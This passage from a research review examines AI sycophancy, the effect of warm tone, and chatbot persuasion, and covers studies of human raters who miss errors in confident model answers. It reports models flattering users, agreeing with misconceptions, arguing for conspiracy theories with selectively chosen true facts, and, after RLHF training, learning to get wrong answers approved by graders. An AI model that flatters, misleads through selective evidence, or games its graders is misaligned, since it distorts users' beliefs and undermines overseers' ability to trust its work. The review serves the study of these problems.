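The bottom row of the table shows the one place where tone clearly mattered. "Moral trust" combines ratings of whether the AI seemed truthful, genuine, considerate and so on. In a neutral tone, agreement raised this trust by 0.61 points. In a warm tone it didn't raise it at all. Put the other way round, a warm tone made the disagreeing reply more trusted and the agreeing reply, if anything, slightly less trusted. The effect is modest, and it is the only effect of tone that remained significant in the *Science* paper after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. (The preprint and the *Science* paper print slightly different figures for it, −0.63 and −0.57.)

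Sun and Wang found something similar in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people that also varied friendliness and agreement separately. When the chatbot was friendly and paid compliments, adapting its answers to the user's opinions made it seem less authentic, and people trusted it less. When it was less friendly, agreement made it seem more authentic. The experiment is small, with about 56 people in each of the four groups, but two studies with different tasks now suggest that the effect of agreement depends on how warm the chatbot is.

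A plausible reason is that people easily recognize flattery when a chatbot both praises them and agrees with everything they say, as they do when a shop assistant compliments them before a sale. If so, an answer that agrees in a matter-of-fact tone should arouse less suspicion than a gushing one.

Real chatbots seem to produce plenty of matter-of-fact agreement. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news article about Cheng's research, describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply never states that the user was right, and it sounds more clinical than complimentary.

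When charm makes a chatbot seem insincere and lowers people's trust in it, that does little to protect their beliefs from its influence. In study 2a, people who read the warm agreeing reply trusted the AI's morals no more than people who read the warm disagreeing one, but they felt two points more in the right.

### Whether people saw agreement as bias

According to the Stanford article, participants reported that agreeing and disagreeing models were objective "at the same rate", which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. The figures in the preprint come from comments that participants wrote in their own words, not from ratings. GPT-4o searched the comments for descriptions of the AI as objective, fair or unbiased, and found them in 7% of comments on agreeing models and 8% of comments on disagreeing models. More than nine in ten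 comments didn't mention objectivity, so they don't show whether their writers had noticed a slant. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory.

Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, describes the problem differently in the same article. He thinks users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic.

The second experiment, study 2b, tested perceived objectivity more directly. Its 801 participants read the neutral-toned replies from study 2a and were told that either an AI or a person had written them. They trusted the adviser more and rated the replies more highly when told it was a person, but the label had no significant effect on their judgments about the quarrel. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, by an extra 0.72 points on the scale for being in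 the right. Seeming objective may make agreement more persuasive. But participants judged the adviser after reading the reply, so being persuaded may have made the adviser seem fair, as with the writers who called their slanted assistant balanced.

Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025) asked about bias itself in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate and affirm one group's views on gun control, and to question a second group's views and open those participants up to other views. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special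 instructions, and a fourth talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, though both had instructions to push in one direction. Participants noticed the slant when it went against their own views, much like the partisans in the hostile news experiment.

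Some of the gap may reflect annoyance, since a chatbot that questions everything a person says is tiresome and people may call it biased for that reason. But annoyance can't explain why participants judged the agreeing chatbot unbiased. They also preferred it to the challenging one when they had a choice, so a company that let people pick would mostly supply the version whose bias users don't notice.

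### One-sided facts and validation

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to the agreeing chatbot made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made views 2.28 points less extreme than those of the group that talked about pets. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

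These changes are small compared with those in study 2a. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times, whereas Cheng's participants had only just learned about the man with the pregnant wife. Rathje's comparison is also less stark, because it compares an agreeing chatbot with a chat about pets rather than with a chatbot that had just told people they were wrong.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated two parts of agreement: giving facts and validating the person's view. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic as they agreed or disagreed, while others gave none. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

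The part of agreement that people liked was different from the part that changed their minds. A facts-only chatbot that picked its facts to suit the user would lose some of its appeal but keep most of its influence. Cutting compliments is therefore unlikely to fix sycophancy, and the selective use of facts that remains is harder to notice. The usual advice that chatbots should support their claims with evidence is also less reliable, since the evidence may be one-sided.

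Cheng and colleagues found a similar omission in their live chats. The agreeing model mentioned the other person's possible view of the quarrel in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disagreeing model. They suggest that this focus on the user may be one reason people became less willing to apologise. The high-street answer has the same fault because it leaves out the neighbours who can't walk far, though a person describing a quarrel at least knows that the other party exists.

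### Why agreement misleads a reasonable person

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence, if they are mistaken about where the evidence comes from.

Their argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. In terms of odds, it says:

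new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose a resident is 60% sure (odds of 1.5 to 1) that closing the high street to cars would help the local cafés. The resident asks a chatbot about it three times, in different words, and gets a supportive answer each time. If the resident assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to support a true belief as a false one, each answer doubles the odds, to 3, then 6, then 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%.

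But if the chatbot supports whatever its users already think, it would have given the same answers had the belief been false. The two chances in the formula are then equal, so each answer multiplies the odds by 1, and the resident should still be 60% sure. The arithmetic that led to 92% was correct, but the three answers only repeated the resident's belief and should not have counted as evidence for it.

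Real models fall between an honest adviser and an echo. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had found the poster at fault, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Suppose such a model also sides with 95% of people who are in the right (an invented figure). Its agreement would multiply the odds that someone is in the right by 95 ÷ 51, or about 1.9, and raise a 60% belief to about 74%. Asking the same model again would add little, because it would probably repeat itself. One supportive answer from such a model is therefore some evidence, and the main danger is counting it several times. To work out how strong that evidence is, the resident would need to know how often the model supports people who are wrong, which a single conversation doesn't reveal.

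Batista and Griffiths make the argument more general by treating a chatbot's replies as examples drawn from some source. A person sees some initial evidence, d₀, settles on a hypothesis, h\*, and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its next example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws an example that would be likely if h\* were true. The person can't see the difference and updates in the normal way. Averaged over all the hypotheses people might start with and all the examples they might receive, the probability of any hypothesis h after the new example, d₁, is

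E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

which is exactly what it was before the conversation. As a group, people have learned nothing.

Individuals feel they have learned a lot. Suppose 100 people start with evidence that favours explanation A over explanation B by 60% to 40%. Sixty of them tell the chatbot that they suspect A, and 40 say B. After enough well-chosen examples, the 60 are almost certain of A and the 40 of B, although the average belief in A is still 60%.

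This differs from confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, because the person in the model isn't looking for support and would accept contrary evidence. The argument depends on the person not suspecting the chatbot, and someone who knows how chatbots behave could discount its answers. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model by Chandra and colleagues at MIT, in which an ideally rational user who talks to a sycophantic AI can fall into "delusional spiraling" even if everything the AI says is true.

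### A guessing game with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. After the first round, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences.

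The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. If someone guessed "goes up by two", one version would offer a sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, and another would offer one that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third took sequences from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. A fourth had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
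|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the chatbot without special instructions. Most people given random sequences still failed, but they learned that their guess was wrong, and their confidence fell sharply. Nearly everyone who used the uninstructed chatbot failed, and confidence in that group rose.

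The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance. The fivefold gap is far too large to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their main hypotheses. About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. If the most confused people dropped out, the true rate of discovery would be lower than 29.5%, but it would still be about a quarter even if all of them had failed.

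In a fifth group, the most relevant to charm, the researchers told the chatbot to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but didn't tell it which sequences to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the chatbot with no instructions, though that difference could also be chance. The praise evidently didn't make the puzzle harder than it was with the ordinary chatbot. The harm came from the choice of examples, just as it came from the choice of facts in Rathje's political conversations.

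The ordinary chatbot may not have been sycophantic. The sequence 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6, and Batista and Griffiths accept that the model may have been staying consistent with the conversation, or treating a guess as a request for supporting examples. The effect on the person guessing is the same either way. Every sequence obeyed the true rule, so checking each one would not have revealed the bias, which lay in the sequences the chatbot left out. Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed this, but people who had would probably not have become more confident.

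The puzzle is abstract, and nobody had a stake in the answer. The small effects in Rathje's experiments suggest that people may be harder to shift on subjects they care about.

### Training a model to be warm

In study 2a, the researchers fixed the verdict and the argument before changing the tone. A company that wants a friendly chatbot can't do that for every answer, so it trains the model to be warm in general, which may affect more than its tone.

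In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Training models to be cold did not have this effect, so the extra errors came from the warmth, not from retraining itself.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models will explain that this is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". The warm models also became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This may be because people who write kindly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to sound kind from human writing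 picks up both habits.

In study 2a, a friendly tone had little effect on readers' judgments when the content stayed almost the same. In a real product the content may change with the tone, so a user who chooses the friendlier of two chatbots may also be choosing the less accurate one. The halo effect would lead that user to trust the friendlier chatbot more, even though its manner is a weak reason to trust it less. Researchers also can't learn how tone affects readers by comparing a warm product with a cold one, because the two will probably differ in what they say.

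### Agreement as a slant and agreement as a disguise

These experiments suggest that agreement, especially when backed by selected facts, is what changes people's beliefs. Rathje and colleagues also found direct evidence that people don't see this agreement as bias. A warm tone alone changed little except how much people trusted the AI's morals, but study 2a didn't ask participants whether the reply was biased. Warmth could therefore still make people slower to report bias, even if it doesn't change their minds about a quarrel.

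In all of these studies, however, the bias that users missed was the chatbot's agreement with them. People who worry about charm usually fear instead that a chatbot will win users over on one matter and then mislead them on another. For example, a resident might oppose closing the high street. The chatbot agrees that the council has handled the plan badly and that nobody consulted the shopkeepers, then gives a one-sided case for closing the street.

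The evidence doesn't settle what that resident would notice. Agreement in a neutral tone made people trust the AI's honesty and competence more, and that trust might carry over to the next thing it says. But people most readily notice a slant against their own view, and the chatbot's sudden change of side might make its earlier agreement look like a tactic. An experiment in which the chatbot first sides with people on an unrelated question would help settle this.

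Fluency is the least tested of the three features, since none of these experiments varied it. A language model wrote or edited every reply in study 2a, and all of them read easily. The older research on typefaces and rhymes suggests that fluency would have a small effect on belief. It could even make bias easier to notice. A reader can easily see that a clear, well-ordered answer about the high street has three sentences on benefits and half a clause on drawbacks, but if the answer were muddled, they might assume it covered the missing drawbacks somewhere.

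## Large trials of what makes a language model persuasive

Fluency also lets a chatbot put far more facts into a conversation than a person could type in the same time. A chatbot might therefore persuade people by giving them information that seems to support its case, or by building rapport, so that they change their minds because they feel liked and understood. If rapport matters most, making chatbots less charming should make them less persuasive, but if information matters most, a dry chatbot could be just as persuasive as a warm one.

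### Eight ways to argue

The largest test is a set of three experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

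The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which a canvasser listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

Instructing the model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing depends more on rapport than most of the other strategies, so its weak result is evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by making people feel understood. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

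Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write in a more orderly or confident way, so some of the effect could come from its style.

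### More persuasion, less accuracy

About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In one experiment, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56%.

Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained only on changes of opinion, much as an ordinary one is trained only on raters'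 choices, so nothing in the data marked a false claim as a fault if people didn't notice it.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, false claims also didn't predict any extra persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

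### Removing rapport and removing facts

Removing one ingredient at a time is a stronger test of the two explanations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed in a conspiracy theory, using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. In corrected data from September 2026, which cover 2,044 people, belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

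In a follow-up, *Just the facts*, 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation. Belief fell when the chatbot was concise, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when people knew it was meant to change their minds. The only version that had no effect on belief was one in which the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

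Boissin and colleagues tested tone more directly in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people. They varied whether the chatbot used a human-like conversational tone and whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert. Neither made a significant difference. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone hardly changed people's judgments about a quarrel, though a human-like tone isn't quite the same as a friendly one.

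These results may make the information explanation look stronger than it is, since a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened and evidence is the obvious reply to it. How the chatbot delivers the facts also seems to matter. Hackenburg's team found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, a conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs compared with a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet. But a conversation can also include more facts and answer a person's particular doubts, so its advantage may not come from rapport.

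Information may also explain changes in opinion better than changes in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

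### Chatbots against paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; earlier versions list Schoenegger first) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid to persuade. Participants took a quiz in which each question had two possible answers. Most of them chatted with either a person or Claude, and the persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for.

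Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Counting followed advice as a hit when it was right and a false alarm when it was wrong, d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart, is about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for the humans. These estimates are rough because they pool different people and questions and partly reflect what quiz takers already knew. They suggest that people could tell right advice from wrong nearly as well with Claude as with a human, but were more willing to follow Claude in general.

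Confident wording may have contributed to Claude's lead. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than people did, and this statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall 7.6-point lead. But Claude's messages were also about five times as long, and the researchers didn't vary the wording separately.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The results depended heavily on the model, the topic and the kind of conversation.

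Newer models did better against stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models were more persuasive than every group.

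The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, which included practicing against the chatbot and seeing what it would have said in their place. They also tested a restricted chatbot whose messages were about as short and slow as the debaters'.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds to reply | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
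| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted chatbot | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted chatbot was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 without the restriction. Confident wording can't explain the unrestricted chatbot's lead here, because that chatbot used fewer words like "absolutely" than the humans did.

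The restriction lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. It also lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by six or seven points, so long, quick replies may build some rapport as well as convey information. But the restricted chatbot seemed more human, so the unrestricted one probably wasn't more persuasive because it seemed like a person.

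### Too many claims to check

These trials suggest that a chatbot doesn't need charm to escape scrutiny. The median conversation in the debating trial lasted 14 minutes. If a chatbot makes 37 checkable claims in that time, the reader has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and type replies. Few people could look up more than one or two. A long list of specific points may also make the chatbot's answer seem complete, so a resident who reads fifteen facts about a car-free high street may be less likely to wonder whether any were left out.

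This is an inference, because the trials measured changes of opinion and rarely asked whether people had noticed a slant. There is also some evidence against it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed without much scrutiny usually fade sooner. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk proportionally at least as much, from 7.3 to 0.4. If the chatbots had worked mainly by overwhelming people, their effect should have faded faster than the humans' did.

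Participants in the same trial did report whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Errors in the automated fact-checking could partly explain the weak correlation, but people clearly weren't good at spotting falsehoods. A slant made of true statements should be even harder to spot.

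Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, then asked how biased the chatbot was. In the first experiment, with 1,092 Americans, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People thought the chatbot promoting the theory had better arguments and was more collaborative. They rated the two chatbots about equally biased, close to the middle of the scale, although 26.5% of the claims made for the theories were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of those made against them.

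People rated both chatbots as equally slanted, which was reasonable because both had instructions to argue one side. But they seem to have missed the difference in accuracy, even though one chatbot was misleading them. The middling ratings may also mean that people underestimated how one-sided both chatbots were, but nobody can tell without an even-handed chatbot for comparison.

### Persuasion by true facts

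These results may not show that people fail to notice bias, since someone who changes their mind after learning accurate and relevant facts has responded sensibly. Persuasion improved people's answers in Liu and colleagues' quiz, where those who answered alone got 70% of the questions right and those whom Claude steered towards the right answers got 82%.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, offer evidence that ordinary political conversations with chatbots can also be beneficial. They had 4,088 Americans each discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots that weren't instructed to persuade. People's opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where a random sample of the public reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. People found some chatbots more enjoyable and accurate than others, but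 the chatbots didn't differ significantly overall in how much they changed opinions. Unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason but didn't test this.

A change of opinion doesn't show that someone missed a slant. The people in *Just the facts* who knew the chatbot's aim still found its evidence convincing, as jurors can when they know which side a prosecutor is on.

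But true facts can also mislead, as they could with Rathje's agreeing chatbots. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for a conspiracy theory fell to 5.9%, so checking the claims one by one would have turned up few errors. Belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points, down from about 12, partly because the model didn't argue for the theory at all in about 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Nine in ten of the theories that people named were false, so most of the people it persuaded ended up further from the truth.

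## Studies of raters who grade model answers

Raters are paid to judge answers, often two side by side, so they ought to be harder to charm than the people in the persuasion trials, who weren't hired to find fault with what they read. Raters' mistakes also matter more, because a reward model learns from their choices which answers to score highly.

Most studies of raters have tested whether raters catch factual errors. The best-known studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Later work has undercut one of the most cited results.

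### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording is part of fluency, which the experiments on tone and agreement did not vary. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how confident wording affects raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to make the answers sound cautious and uncertain in some cases, as if the model didn't know the topic, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Paid raters marked each answer for several kinds of error, and other raters scored its overall quality. The three researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

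The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a false statement, or found that the answer misrepresented the text it was responding to.

| Style | False statement: raters | False statement: researchers | Misrepresentation: raters | Misrepresentation: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

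Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Raters caught at most roughly 9% of the false assertive answers (2.2 out of 24.6) and 57% of the false cautious ones. These limits assume that every answer raters marked as false really was false.

The raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p for each pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two answers.

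The models wrote new answers for each style, so raters didn't see the same errors in two tones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to spot. The researchers also checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five styles, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The raters' own figures are harder to dismiss. Raters reported false statements three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, and the researchers' checks give no reason to think the cautious answers contained more of them.

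Hosking and colleagues also found a halo effect. To test attention, they sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more false statements and contradictions in them, even though an answer to the wrong question is no more likely to be false.

False statements also had little effect on the overall scores, while refusing to answer lowered them the most. A reward model trained on such scores would learn much more about refusals than about accuracy. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that raters can mistake fluency for truth. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine had used rating scales to judge whether AI answers were correct and complete. Some studies reporting that a chatbot matches doctors may therefore have partly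 measured how well it writes.

If raters like confident answers, training on their preferences should make models sound more confident. Across the answers that Hosking and colleagues collected, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may just sound more assured. They also compared Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of preference data, with Cohere's Command, which was trained using preference scores but not reinforcement learning. At the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, which seems right, since the two models differ in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Still, Command shows that a model can score well without sounding as assertive as Llama 2.

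### Programmers who could run the code

Low pay and little time might explain much of what those raters missed. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers better conditions. The programmers saw ChatGPT's answer to a programming question beside a human answer from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They could search the web and run the code, and each tested part of at least one answer. They still failed to recognise incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time.

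Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with only 12 people they could easily have overlooked a real link. The participants' accounts may be wrong, since people can misjudge what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did. Kabir and colleagues also didn't show anyone the same wrong answers in clumsy prose, so the 39% may mostly reflect how hard it is to find a mistake in unfamiliar code.

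Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. They may have noticed some of the errors and found the explanations useful anyway. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-organised language, while two preferred the casual tone of the human answers.

This version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and 52% of the 517 answers the researchers checked contained errors. Current models write much better code, so raters have fewer errors to catch but also less reason to look for them. Judging by the 2026 debating trial, better models have not clearly made people better at spotting falsehoods.

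### Agreeing answers against correct ones

Raters also affect how readily a model agrees with its users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 labelled the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's views. The study then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same.

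Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters chose it. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, but when two answers were otherwise equal, they leaned towards the one that agreed with the user.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. Easy ones included the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and among the hardest was the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed with it persuasively. The researchers got this answer by having a model write 4,096 attempts and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

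The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer may have scored higher for its detail as much as for its agreement. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time.

Even that 45% may not reflect a preference for agreement. The researchers graded the difficulty of each misconception by the probability Claude 2 assigned to its being true. Claude 2's reward model probably shared many of Claude 2's errors, so it may have scored some of the agreeing answers higher because it misjudged them as correct.

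The researchers then asked five raters, without internet access, to choose between the agreeing answer and the explained correction in each pair. The raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were onlookers, like those in Vonk's studies of flattery, rather than the users who had stated the misconceptions. The experiment therefore tests whether a well-written falsehood can fool a rater, but gives little evidence about how users grade a chatbot that agrees with them.

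Later work partly supports the claim that preference training makes models sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer because a user objected, while every version with further training did so at least some of the time. But further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so raters may be only part of the cause. Sharma and colleagues had already found some sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began.

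Researchers have studied how often models flatter people much more than they have studied whether people notice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and concluded that this research did not evaluate human perception. A few experiments have begun to do so, including Rathje's experiments with political conversations and the 2026 study that compared different levels of validation.

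### Approval after training on feedback

Training might make a model's remaining errors harder to find, even if raters miss only a few at first. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people grade a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to grade each question. In the other, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to grade each program.

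The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and the other on judgments of arguments about the same kind of story. For programming, they used a few simple automatic tests instead of human graders. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

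| Task | Change in share of answers approved | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely rose, but people approved more of its answers. With the specialised reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

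The graders became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity. If they had only become more lenient, they would have approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones. With the general reward model, approvals rose by 9.4 per hundred answers and graders' mistakes rose by 7.4. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, about 8.4 of the extra approvals went to wrong answers and only 1.0 to right ones. In the programming task, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The graders hadn't become lazy either, since they spent at least as long on the trained model's answers.

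In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious problems in how the researchers had trained the model. The software had cut the stories so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model hadn't seen the story either. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

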